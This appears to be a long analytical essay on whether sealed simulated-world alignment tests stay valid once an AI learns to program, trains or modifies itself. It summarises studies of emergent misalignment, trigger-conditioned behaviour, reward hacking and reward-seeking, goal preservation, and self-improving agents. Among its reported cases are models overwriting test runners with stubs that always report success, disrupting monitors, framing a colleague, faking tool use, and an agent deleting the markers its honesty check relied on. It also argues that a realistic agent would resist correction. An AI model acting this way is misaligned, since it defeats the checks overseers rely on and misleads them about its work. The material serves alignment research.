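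Dubiński and colleagues suggest an explanation for why dilution works this way. Fine-tuning can fit the bad examples by shifting the model's behaviour in general or by teaching it a habit for one kind of situation. Adding good conversations discourages the general shift, because a model that had shifted would get them wrong. Those conversations contain little about how to behave in a Python template, so the model keeps the habit there.

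The second remedy worked much better than the first. A rate of 0.41% is about ten of the 2,400 answers the researchers sampled, compared with perhaps one without the cue. This is too low to worry someone who only wants a polite chatbot, but it could matter more for an AI that makes thousands of decisions a day, nearly all in code.

The result for insecure code requested for teaching revises what Betley and colleagues had found. Their models seemed to stay aligned after training on such code, but GPT-4.1 turned out to be misaligned when prompts included the words that had made the request legitimate. In GPT-4o the effect was only 0.3%. Training on secure code caused no misalignment in either test.

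The third remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to the training examples that makes the bad behaviour look expected. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", hoping that training would tie the flaws to the instruction rather than to the model's general behaviour. The trained model behaved well when given no instruction, but harmless instructions, such as one to be truth-seeking, brought misaligned answers back. The same instructions did not cause misaligned answers in the original model.

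Some of the cues were hard to foresee. In another experiment, the researchers trained models on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The inoculation was an instruction about adopting unexpected characters. After this training, an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters could make a model say that it was Hitler.

Misaligned answers were less common with training methods closer to reinforcement learning, though Dubiński and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning itself. When GPT-4.1 learned from wrong answers it had written itself, the inoculating instruction later brought out misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the wrong answers. Including written reasoning in the examples cut the rate for DeepSeek-V3.1 from 6.3% to 3.1%.

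Teaching the AI to program and then sending it back to the village would therefore repair the sealed test only if the second test included programming. The village has no Python templates and no users who want code, so a retest without programming would resemble the plain questions in the table. Even if the AI could be made to forget where it had been, it could pass that retest while its behaviour at a computer had become much worse.

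### Cheating that training rewards

Few developers would deliberately teach an AI to harm users, so it matters whether ordinary training can have a similar effect by accident. This is most likely to happen in reinforcement learning on code. If the AI finds a loophole in the program that scores its code, training makes it more likely to exploit that loophole again, which is called reward hacking. In a November 2025 paper, Anthropic researchers examined whether a model that learns to do this becomes misaligned elsewhere. Two groups have since studied the same question with models that anyone can download, and got different answers.

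For *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom trained four models at the UK AI Security Institute on competition programming problems whose scoring had three deliberate loopholes. The models were two sizes of Olmo 3, whose makers publish its entire training process, and two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-OSS.

In some runs, the prompt described the loopholes and told the model not to use them. All four models still learned to cheat during training in most of these runs. In other runs, the researchers first trained the models on about 70,000 invented documents describing the loopholes, such as news articles and blog posts, and then left the loopholes out of the prompt. Both Olmo models learned to cheat this way, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

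Afterwards, the researchers gave each model six tests of misalignment. The table shows the average score and the two tests the models failed most often. It includes some of the worst results from the first method and every run of the second method in which a model learned to cheat.

| Model | How it knew of the loopholes | Average over six tests | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
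| Olmo 7B | Prompt | 4.0% | 18% | 1% |
| Olmo 32B | Prompt | 6.4% | 27% | 7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Prompt | 4.1% | 4% | 18% |
| Olmo 7B, first run | Documents | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | Documents | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | Documents | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | Documents | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

The averages are low, and a single test accounts for most of the highest average. The first two runs with documents used the same model and method and differed only in the random seed, yet one trained model framed a colleague in 65% of cases and the other in 39%. The outcome for one trained model is a poor predictor of the outcome for the next, as with the 50 image classifiers of D'Amour and colleagues.

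Golechha and colleagues also trained models on the same problems with the loopholes closed, which shows how much of the misalignment came from cheating. In the runs with documents, Olmo 32B was clearly more misaligned than this baseline. The difference was less certain for Olmo 7B, because its baseline had also become slightly more misaligned. This is slight evidence that training on code can cause some misalignment even without cheating.

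Two of the models, Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B, scored worse on the tests after training on the documents alone, before they had attempted any programming problems. An AI from the village would have a lot to read when it learned to program, and some of it would be about how people cheat and break into systems.

The second group trained GPT-OSS 120B and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 on a much wider range of coding tasks with loopholes, without telling the models about the loopholes. Both models found them and began to cheat often. GPT-OSS 120B often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. When it could not overwrite some tests, it replaced the program that ran them with a dummy that always reported success. Both models also cheated more on tasks unlike those in training. But they scored about zero on the six tests of misalignment, except that Kimi sometimes tried to disrupt a monitor, as it had before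 the training.

This group then tried to make cheating more likely to lead to broader misalignment. From partway through training, it told the model that reward hacking was a clear sign of a broken and misaligned AI. Cheating fell for a while and then recovered, but the model still did not become misaligned in other ways. The researchers' best guess is that the model had learned a set of tricks and some inclination to use them, but its character had not changed. Neither of the two models was immune, since both became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on bad examples.

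The two groups disagree less than it seems. The only model both trained was GPT-OSS 120B. In Golechha and colleagues' runs with hints in the prompt, GPT-OSS 120B's misalignment barely rose, and when they accidentally combined documents and hints, it learned to cheat but became less misaligned. Most of the bad results come from Olmo, and the worst followed training on documents about reward hacking, which the second group did not use. Such documents may teach a model to classify cheating as a vice and associate it with other vices. The second group's models may also have been conditionally misaligned in ways that its tests did not detect.

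Cheating at code therefore doesn't reliably turn a model against people. But the narrower change is still a problem for a sealed test, because an AI that never forged an entry in the village's tally could finish its programming course with a habit of tampering with whatever measures its work.

### Working for the grader

The habit may have a more general form. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, in which a model works out what would score well and acts on that. A model can seek reward without reward hacking. For example, it may notice that it could cheat, reason that a grader would probably catch it, and do the work honestly. It then behaves as its developers intended, but it would lose this reason for honesty if the grader were removed.

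A reward-seeking model and an honest one behave alike whenever the grader rewards honesty. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a test that makes them behave differently. The researchers fine-tune two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed. Both copies then do the same coding task, which they can finish only by breaking a promise to be honest. If each copy's behaviour follows what it learned about the grader, the model is seeking reward. The researchers use documents instead of stating the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve the prompt or recognise a test.

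The experiment compared versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a long run of reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, with no safety training. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the effect of the belief had grown from 16 percentage points to 78.

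The late version was therefore more honest than the early one when it thought honesty was to its advantage. Broken promises fell from 24% to 9% in that condition, so judges who looked only at it might have concluded that training was improving the model.

Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend across 14 coding evaluations, using documents about harmless style choices such as which quotation marks to use. The trend was much weaker or absent when the documents described a conflict between two authorities and neither was the grader, so the models had not just become more suggestible. Training GPT-OSS 120B to cheat through reward hacking also increased its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

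The trend may not be universal. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it by comparing versions of Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find it. Olmo's training differed from o3's in many ways, and nobody has yet shown which ones matter. Published models also get safety training, which these versions of o3 lacked, although Højmark and colleagues doubt that standard methods would be enough.

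In Cannell's design, the agents never receive their scores, so that they cannot learn to please the judges. A programming course with automatic scoring would undo that precaution. An AI that had never heard of graders would have its work graded thousands of times a day, and it would score higher the more accurately it guessed what the grader checks.

### Why some habits spread

Developers would depend less on tests if they could predict which habits a course will strengthen. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes such predictions using a method from population genetics. It found that a model's behaviour just before reinforcement learning gives some idea of its behaviour afterwards, but that a particular behaviour can become much more or less common. Predictions improved when they also accounted for how much the scoring favoured the behaviour.

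The method applies to a kind of reinforcement learning in which a model makes several attempts at each task and training compares their scores. Let π be the share of attempts that show some behaviour, and let A be how far those attempts score above the group's average, in standard deviations. With each batch of attempts, the logarithm of the behaviour's weight in the model increases by

kπA,

where k is a constant that depends on the training set-up.

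Suppose there are only two behaviours, cheating and honest work, and cheating scores g standard deviations higher. Scores are measured from the group's average, so A is (1 − π)g and the increase is kπ(1 − π)g. The increase is about 0.001 × k × g if one attempt in a thousand is a cheat, and 0.25 × k × g, or 250 times as much, if half of them are. A rare way of cheating therefore spreads very slowly at first and then quickly. If the scoring catches and penalises cheating, g is negative and cheating dies out.

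Testing an AI in the village measures neither π nor g. The village has no software tests to edit, so π is zero there whatever the AI's character, and g depends on the scoring in a course that the AI has not yet taken. Suppose two AIs have equally clean records in the village, but at the start of the course one tries to cheat in one attempt in a thousand and the other in one in twenty. Cheating will at first spread about 48 times as fast in the second. If an agent that forges records also tends to edit tests, adding a tally that agents could forge to the village might help distinguish the two AIs.

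Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a general framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Teun van der Weij and colleagues, including co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, want to find out which pressures spread misaligned traits so that developers can address the cause. They report that experiments across different reinforcement-learning pipelines support the framework.

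Varied training may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to argue that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. In the model, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant by the end of training, even if it is very unlikely at the start.

Suppose a course has 100 kinds of task, each with its own loophole. A trick for one loophole earns reward in only 1% of the tasks, so training strengthens it only there. The habit of working out what the grader checks can earn reward in all 100 kinds, so training can strengthen it up to 100 times as often. The same reasoning would apply to an honest habit that earns reward everywhere, such as reading the instructions carefully.

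This complicates the lesson of CoinRun, where agents learned the right goal once the coin's position varied a little, so that reaching the coin no longer always meant reaching the right-hand end. Separating honest work from pleasing the grader would require tasks where the two differ, and by definition the grader cannot mark those correctly. Adding more ordinary tasks could strengthen the habit of pleasing the grader.

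### Which lessons carry the risk

Training an AI on correct code, written for people who asked for it, appears to be fairly safe. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 both stayed aligned after training on secure code, even when the researchers used cues, and the only sign of trouble was the slight drift in Golechha and colleagues' smaller Olmo model. The critics' worry is therefore too broad if they think that learning to program corrupts an AI by itself.

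Training examples in which a trusted helper quietly harms the person it is helping are much more dangerous. They don't have to be common or involve code. A 5% share was enough to produce a model that misbehaved when a trigger appeared. A developer could try to filter these examples out of a programming course, but security flaws are easy to overlook.

Flawed automatic scoring is harder to avoid because automatic scoring is so useful. Developers can have a program check millions of attempts at a coding problem without any human reading them, which they cannot do for most qualities people value in a neighbour. Training may then reward whatever the checks miss. The experiments so far suggest that an AI trained this way usually becomes a cheat or a reward-seeker before it becomes malicious, and GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 did not become malicious.

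Training can also improve dispositions. OpenAI reported in June 2026 that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios designed to encourage beneficial traits improved a model's behaviour on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas that the training did not cover, and that the improvement persisted under adversarial pressure. Developers could include such scenarios in the programming course, and Dubiński and colleagues' results suggest setting many of them inside programming tasks. Mixing good conversations into training on insecure code did not stop models from misbehaving when a prompt looked like code, and a little of that misbehaviour remained even after later training on 10,000 good conversations.

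Two developers could therefore start with the same AI, well-behaved in the sealed world, and end up with AIs that can program but have very different dispositions, depending on how they chose their training examples and how carefully they checked their scoring. Freezing the AI's weights after the sealed test would avoid this problem, but its programming skill would then be limited to what it could learn from its manuals and notes.

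## Self-modification and successor AIs

Developers change the AI from outside when they teach it to program. Once it can program, the AI can also edit the code that runs it, add to its own instructions and memory, or write and train a new AI. If it does, the system acting in the real world is no longer the one that grew up in the sealed world and was scored by the judges. How well the scores predict the new system's behavior depends on whether an AI that can change itself would keep its current dispositions.

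### Why an agent might protect its goals

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification. An agent deciding whether to change its goal can judge the change only by its current goal. If it wants the villagers to be well fed, it can foresee that a version of itself with some other goal would feed fewer of them, so it counts the change as a loss. Omohundro called such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

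If the AI that passed the sealed test is generally aligned, its drive to preserve its goals helps, because it would use its programming skill to stay aligned. But an AI that passed because it wanted the approval of the villagers in the sealed world would have the same reason to keep that goal, and to stop its developers from correcting it.

Omohundro acknowledged exceptions in which an AI has reason to change its own goals. An AI that expects blackmail might change its utility function so that it strongly disvalues giving in, and let potential blackmailers see the change. They would then have no reason to threaten it, and its original goal would be better served than if it had made no change. Similarly, an AI whose code people can read might find that it can win their trust only by actually adopting the goals they want it to have.

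Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when the argument for goal preservation holds. At each step in their model, the agent chooses an ordinary action and also chooses the utility function or the policy it will have at the next step. (A policy is the rule that picks its actions.) Each step has a value u between 0 and 1, and later steps count for less, so the agent maximises the expected value of

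u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …,

where γ is a number below 1. If γ is 0.9, the most an agent can get is 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10.

In one example, an AI plays chess by typing moves and earns rewards for legal moves and wins. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it types the command depends on how it evaluates the future.

| Agent | Utility function it judges by | Policy it expects to follow | What it does with the power to change itself |
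|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Present or future | Gives itself a utility function that is always at its maximum |
| Ignorant | The one it has now | Present | May change itself or not, because it sees no difference |
| Realistic | The one it has now | Future | Makes only changes that are harmless by its present standard |

Suppose honest play earns an average of 0.5 a step, or 5 over ten steps. The hedonistic agent counts what the new function would return, so it expects 10 and types the command. The realistic agent sees that its future self would no longer care about chess. If that self would earn only 0.1 a step by the old function, the realistic agent values the command at 1 and keeps playing. The ignorant agent also uses the old function but assumes it will play as before whatever it does to itself, so it expects 5 either way and may type the command by accident.

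Everitt and colleagues proved that any policy a realistic agent switches to will still choose the best actions according to the agent's original utility function. Hibbard had proved a weaker result in *Model-based Utility Functions*, for an agent that modifies itself only when it expects a strict gain. The proof by Everitt and colleagues also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily.

The proof depends on the strong assumptions that the agent always picks the best action, that it knows what each change to itself would do, and that nothing outside it reacts to those changes. The last assumption is false in the blackmail case and in any laboratory where people read the AI's code. The guarantee covers only the course of events that the agent's own choices lead to. The agent could still tamper with the chess program to make it report wins that never happened, because that would not alter the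 utility function.

The proof doesn't help if the original utility function was wrong, since a realistic agent will resist correction. An agent whose utility function is supposed to change as it learns people's values even has a reason to rewrite itself so that it stops learning. This complicates Cannell's plan, in which agents start out selfish and are supposed to become altruistic as they develop. Agents in the village can't interfere with their own development, but Cannell would use simboxes to find a good design and then train the final AI outside them. If that AI learned to program while it was still selfish, it might try to stay selfish.

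### Small errors over many generations

Real agents do not always pick the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, showed that the guarantee then fails. They considered an agent whose choices may fall short of the best by up to ε, measured in the discounted value that the agent maximises. After t steps of possible self-modification, the value it could lose from then on is, in the worst case, about

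ε/γ^(t − 1),

up to the maximum of 1/(1 − γ). The loss grows because the agent discounts the future. From where it stands now, a disaster 60 steps away looks tiny, so a change that leads to it can fall within the permitted error.

With γ at 0.9 and ε at 0.01, the possible loss starts at 0.01 and grows to about 0.1 after 23 steps, 1 after 45, and the maximum of 10 after 67. Judges in the village would hardly notice that an agent's choices were 0.01 short of the best.

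An agent that always picks the best action but has slightly wrong knowledge is much safer. If its utility function is off by up to 0.01 a step, it can lose about 0.2 out of 10, and the loss does not grow with time. Tětek and colleagues stress that these are worst cases and that many agents would do better. They also assume that the agent can make any change to itself at any time and that no human ever corrects it.

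Errors can also build up when each AI builds the next. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has said that developers might soon build an AI smart enough to develop its own successor. Suppose each generation has a 99% chance of keeping the alignment of the one before, independently of the others, and alignment, once lost, never returns. The chance that alignment survives n generations is then 0.99^n, which is about 61% for 50 generations and 37% for 100. Clark gives a similar example, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*, in which a method that works 99.9% of the time falls to about 95% after 50 generations and 60% after 500.

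These figures depend heavily on the error rate staying constant. A more capable AI might be better at aligning its successor. If the error rate began at 1% and halved with each generation, about 98% of lines would stay intact forever. But the rate could rise, because each AI would have to align something more intelligent than itself. Nobody has measured this rate for AIs that design whole successors, though researchers have watched simpler systems change themselves.

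### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. Such a proof is impossible for most changes to a real AI. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that, instead of requiring a proof, changes its own code and then tests how well the new version solves programming problems.

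The system starts with one simple coding agent, a language model with tools for running commands and editing files. The agent reads the records of its own attempts, proposes an improvement and writes it into its own code, but the language model's weights never change. If the new version still runs and can still edit code, it joins an archive. The system then picks another agent from the archive to repeat the process, favouring agents that score well and have few descendants.

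After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real software, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better editing tools and learned to make several attempts at a task and choose the best. Zhang and colleagues kept the agents in isolated environments and found no sign of malicious behaviour.

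The researchers then gave the system a different goal, which was to stop the language model from pretending to use tools. The model sometimes wrote that it had run some tests and that all of them had passed, when it had run nothing. To detect this, the researchers had the agent's software put special markers in the log whenever the model really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, it was imitating a tool call. An agent could score up to 2 by avoiding such imitations and using real tools throughout.

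One agent got a perfect score after only two modifications in its lineage. It had removed the markers that the check relied on, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the check could no longer detect when the model was pretending. Another agent scored 1.67 without gaming the check. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and found that agents gamed the check more often when the code was not hidden.

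The agent may not have meant to defeat the check, since a comment in its new code describes the change as a switch to a more structured format. But the system favours agents with high scores whatever their intentions. Omohundro's argument gives little reassurance, because it concerns an agent that judges changes by its own goals, and in the Darwin Gödel Machine an outside score determines which versions are likely to have descendants. A careful and honest first agent could have dishonest descendants if dishonesty raised their scores.

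Zhang and colleagues did not let the agents change how the archive worked or how the system chose among agents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two less restricted systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, which can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

### Agents that become less safe as they improve

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) looks for "misevolution", or unintended harm from an agent's self-improvement. It studies agents that changed their own model weights, memory, tools or workflow (the sequence of steps they follow on a task).

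In the memory experiment, an agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through three rounds of SWE-bench tasks and wrote down strategies that had helped. In the workflow experiment, a system built on Qwen2.5-72B spent 20 rounds looking for a better way to solve programming problems. The researchers gave both agents harmful coding requests before and after these changes. As a simple remedy, they then tried adding an instruction to treat memories only as references or to pay attention to safety when choosing an answer.

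| What changed | Response to harmful requests | Before | After | After, with the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Carried out | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

Neither agent's weights changed in this experiment, so freezing an AI's weights after the sealed test would not prevent its own notes from changing how it behaves. The notes here were only about fixing software, and they may have led the agent to treat each new request as another coding job.

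The new workflow also looked harmless. It produced three answers and picked the best one. In the cases the researchers examined, it tended to pick the most detailed answer, which is sensible for ordinary requests but makes the response to a harmful request more dangerous.

Safety declined gradually in some experiments and suddenly in others. Models that trained themselves on coding problems they invented became gradually less safe over 200 steps, and later safety training reversed only part of the decline. A customer-service agent that learned from its memories stayed safe for more than 50 rounds, then suddenly became less safe. It had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating for it, and begun to associate refunds with high ratings. The researchers used only ten test questions, so the exact timing is unreliable. A constant 1% risk per generation would describe neither pattern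 well.

Shao and colleagues also had agents write a tool for one task and reuse it in a second task, where a carelessly written tool could do damage. Across eight models, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. There is no earlier figure to compare this with, so it is stronger evidence that the agents were careless than that they had got worse.

Some of these failures can occur without a computer. A villager who settles disputes could learn that generous verdicts win praise, and start giving away other people's property. A long enough sealed test could catch that, but it could not catch an AI that reorganised its own workflow or wrote itself a faulty software tool.

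### Whether a sealed world can imitate self-improvement

A more basic difficulty, raised by a commenter on Cannell's 2022 post, is that a gain in intelligence is harder to imitate in a simbox than a gain in power. Operators can imitate a gain in power by giving an agent new abilities, such as magic. To imitate a gain in intelligence, they could give it more computing power, but the first AIs of this kind would probably already be using nearly all they could get. They could also give it a better algorithm, but if they knew one, they would have used it from the start. They therefore cannot test how an agent would behave after a discovery that nobody has made yet.

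Cannell replied that there may be few such discoveries left. On this view, brains are close to the physical limits of efficiency and already use nearly optimal learning algorithms, which are simpler than people once expected. An AI that matched the brain would then have little room to improve, and a sudden leap in intelligence would be very unlikely. If some room remained, the operators could add each new algorithm to later simboxes, and AIs that had passed could enter the real world and help design better ones.

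The commenter agreed that present trends made a sudden leap unlikely, because each increase in computing power and data brings a smaller gain in ability than the last. But those trends don't measure what an AI gains by improving its own thinking. There might also be much better designs that evolution could not reach, such as a brain-like network joined to a fast conventional processor. If so, the commenter thought, simboxes would be of limited use, and researchers should look for goals that provably stay safe as an AI becomes far more capable.

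When the two argued, nobody had built an AI that improved itself substantially. The Darwin Gödel Machine has since shown that an AI can more than double its score without changing its underlying model, so that agent had plenty of room for improvement. Cannell's limit applies to systems that match the brain, so this result doesn't refute it. The improvements were also fairly ordinary, and on SWE-bench the best agent only matched a good human-designed open-source agent.

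AI companies expect AI to do more of the work of AI research. Simon Willison quotes a prediction, apparently Anthropic's, that Claude will be able to find compute multipliers entirely by itself. These are improvements that let a company train an equally intelligent model with less computing power. They stack, so two fourfold multipliers would cut the computing power needed to a sixteenth. In a preprint, Lermen (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects a fully automated research system by 2028, and that in May 2026 Clark gave a 60% chance of AI research without any human involvement by the end of 2028. Lermen cautions readers to take such statements in context, since they come from commercial labs. But when other researchers interviewed 25 leading AI researchers, 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

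None of this shows how close AI is to Cannell's limit. But even without a sudden leap, steady progress would be enough to produce an AI that runs on algorithms nobody had when its ancestor was in the village, so the commenter's objection still applies. Slow progress does help Cannell in one way, because it gives the operators time to test each new algorithm in a simbox before anyone uses it outside.

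### Retesting each generation

AlexFromSafeTransition proposed a procedure of this kind in 2023. No AI may improve itself until it has passed the sealed test. An AI that passes then designs a slightly more intelligent AI, which the operators run only inside a fresh simbox. If the new AI passes, it designs the next. AlexFromSafeTransition compares new AI designs to new rockets, any of which may blow up, and would not trust AIs to succeed every time at aligning their successors.

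The more failures the sealed test can detect, the more retesting would slow the build-up of errors. Suppose again that 1% of new designs are misaligned, and the operators discard every design that fails the test and ask for another. The table shows the chance that a line of AIs is still aligned.

| Share of misaligned designs that the test catches | After 50 generations | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
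| None | 61% | 37% |
| Half | 78% | 60% |
| 90% | 95% | 90% |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. Designs that fail only when they can program all count as misses.

An AI that has only lived in the village cannot design another AI until it learns to program. The operators would then be giving it one of the most consequential programming jobs there is, based on a test that involved no programming.

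The designer would also know about the simbox because it grew up in one, so its successor's ignorance would be a weaker safeguard. A designer with bad aims could build an AI that behaves well in any world without computers but changes once it sees code. That AI would have nothing to hide during its test because it would not know that it was going to change. Even an honest designer might go wrong if its task were to produce an AI that passes, just as the agent that removed the markers produced exactly what its test measured. Hiding the checks made gaming less frequent in that experiment, but a designer that grew up inside the test would already know a lot about it.

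The procedure works only for successors that start with no knowledge. An AI that has edited its own code remembers computers, so the operators cannot return it to the sealed world without erasing much of what they want to test. They could instead raise a new AI from the edited design, but changes to memories, coding tools or workflows would have no effect in a world with nothing to program.

Retesting would also take time. Cannell expects an AI to need about 20 years of experience, which developers could compress about a hundredfold by running many copies at once and pooling what they learn. Each generation would then take about ten weeks, and 50 in a row would take ten years. Some agents already change much faster. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a task.

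## Giving the sealed world a substitute for programming

If some failures appear only once an AI can program, the operators could put something like programming into the village. In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, Cannell proposes a system of magic, mainly as a substitute for technology in general. Agents would have good reason to study magic because it would help them survive, and their success would show how inventive they are. The world's writers could also fit centuries of invention into a short history, with spells that correspond to nuclear weapons, nanotechnology or the uploading of minds. Almost every society without modern technology has believed in magic, so it need not look odd in the village.

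A spell that destroys a city shows whether an agent will use a weapon, but reveals little about programming. The participant who suggested magic in the 2023 discussion meant something closer to code. Sam Hughes's novel *Ra* has magic of this kind. *Book review. Ra (novel) 2018* (2020) describes its basic spells for inspecting an object or a new place and its longer ones for manipulating matter, and calls this magic computer programming without the computers.

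### What the magic would have to do

To stand in for programming, the magic would need at least five properties.

- Instructions combine, so an agent can build long spells out of short ones and do things that the world's designers never thought of.
- Spells run unattended. They keep working while the caster is asleep, and nobody approves each step.
- Copying a spell costs almost nothing, so one bad decision can take effect in a thousand places.
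- Spells can reach the records by which other people judge the caster.
- Spells can alter minds, including the caster's own.

Designers can let an AI reach the records without any code. *REALab* (2020) describes a simulated world in which the feedback that guides an agent's learning is stored in objects the agent can touch. In the experiments of *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), a pair of blocks stored each feedback value as the distance between them. An agent could earn 1 point for a small apple or 10 for a large one behind a door, but it could also push or throw the blocks. Moving one block corrupted only the next step's feedback, while moving the other corrupted all later feedback. In a sealed world where the AI lives as a villager, tally stones could serve as the blocks.

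### A village with runes

The sealed world could be a village where people carve runes on clay tablets, and each tablet acts by itself while it lies in daylight. The runes can make a tablet look at a place, move a small object, count, repeat a step, act only if a condition holds, or carve another tablet. A rarer rune changes what a person remembers or wants.

The council asks an agent to keep twelve fields watered. Each day, a council tablet checks the soil and drops one pebble into the agent's jar for every field that is wet. The agent carves a spell that checks a field each dawn and carries water to it from the river if the soil is dry. It makes twelve copies, which earn it twelve pebbles a day without further work. A much shorter spell would move a pebble from the riverbank into the jar every minute, adding 720 pebbles in twelve hours of daylight.

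The runes also test ordinary care. To save carving, the agent can write a watering spell that copies itself once a day. The number of tablets then doubles daily and passes a million on the twentieth day. If each tablet takes one ten-litre bucket a day from the river, together they take more than ten million litres, and the people downstream may have no water. A careful agent would write a stopping condition into the spell.

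The table compares this village with the four ways in which programming could change an AI's behaviour.

| Effect of programming | What the runes can test | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| New means for an existing aim | Forged pebbles, reckless copying, altered memories | Harm that depends on real software and networks |
| Learning that it is a program and its world was a test | Nothing, as long as the seal holds | The whole effect |
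| Training that changes its dispositions | Whether lessons in harmful spells make it worse in other matters | Changes caused by the real programming course |
| Changing itself or building a successor | Whether it rewrites its own wishes or makes obedient servants | Gains in intelligence that nobody can imitate yet |

The runes are most useful for testing how an agent behaves when it gains new means to its ends. An agent that wants only pebbles now has an easy way to get them, so a clean record is stronger evidence of alignment than it was when the tally was in a locked tower.

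If the failure is a change in disposition, a test using runes may miss it even when the agent already has it. Dubiński and colleagues tested models from an earlier study that had been trained, without any inoculating instruction, on answers matching Hitler's biography. When the test prompt also had no instruction, these models said they were Hitler in 31% of cases. An instruction to be funny when role-playing raised this to 69%, and one to adopt an unexpected character lowered it to zero. If one line of text can change behavior that much, a habit that an AI picks up while writing Python may not show when it carves runes, or vice versa.

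### How close the magic can come to code

The runes are already enough to build a computer. Two jars of pebbles, with rules for adding a pebble, removing one and checking whether a jar is empty, can in principle carry out any calculation that a modern computer can, though extremely slowly and only if the jars are big enough. Minecraft players have built working computers inside the game from redstone, a material that carries signals. The villagers could do the same without knowing the word "computer". One of them might use tablets to predict the harvest, then to imitate a small village, and then begin to wonder whether its own village is an imitation too.

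Because of such suspicions, AlexFromSafeTransition, in the discussion of *A way to make solving alignment 10.000 times easier*, wanted to test in a world without programming first. This order is sensible because each method is first tested when the seal is strongest. For the second world, the operators should raise a new agent by the same method, because one that remembered a village without runes might become suspicious when they appeared.

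The operators then have to decide how much the runes should resemble code. Let m be the chance that the magic brings out a conditionally aligned agent's failure if the agent suspects nothing, and s the chance that it suspects a test and hides the failure. The test exposes the failure with probability

m(1 − s).

The odds of general to conditional alignment were 5 to 3 after the test without programming. The table shows how a pass in the second world would change these odds, using invented values for m and s.

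| Kind of magic | m | s | Chance of exposing the failure | Odds after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few fixed charms | 20% | 5% | 19% | 5 to 2.4 |
| Runes that combine | 60% | 30% | 42% | 5 to 1.7 |
| A near copy of real code | 90% | 90% | 9% | 5 to 2.7 |

The most realistic magic does worst here because the agent nearly always sees through it. Nobody has measured m or s for any such system, so the best compromise is unknown.

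Cannell would avoid the problem by changing the physics of the simulated worlds so that matter could not support computation. Minds would be separate from matter, as in dualist philosophy. This would rule out a computer made of tablets or flowing water. It would also rule out most of what makes the runes resemble programming, because a computer can be built from instructions that combine, count and repeat.

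Cannell gave this answer to Peter McCluskey, who reviewed the proposal in November 2022 and liked the idea of testing dangerous technology through magic. McCluskey's main concern was that an alignment test needs realism, while containment requires a world that reveals little. A village is probably big enough to expose many kinds of psychopathy, but showing how an AI treats outsiders would take a larger society. An AI might also be less ambitious in a world with few resources than it would be in ours. But if the world seems to offer vast resources, the AI may try to turn a planet into a machine for thinking, and the simulation won't be able to keep up.

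McCluskey also thought a key test would be how the AI handles mind uploading, for example whether it would pressure people to upload before they were satisfied that the copy was faithful. Cannell agreed, but admitted that imitating uploading may be harder in a world whose physics does not allow computation.

Cannell saw no reason for testing alignment to require more realism than training intelligence. In his view, what matters is having enough other agents of sufficient quality and variety, and computer-run characters can fill out the population at little extra cost, as they do in games. McCluskey doubted that a reasonable population would add so little to the cost.

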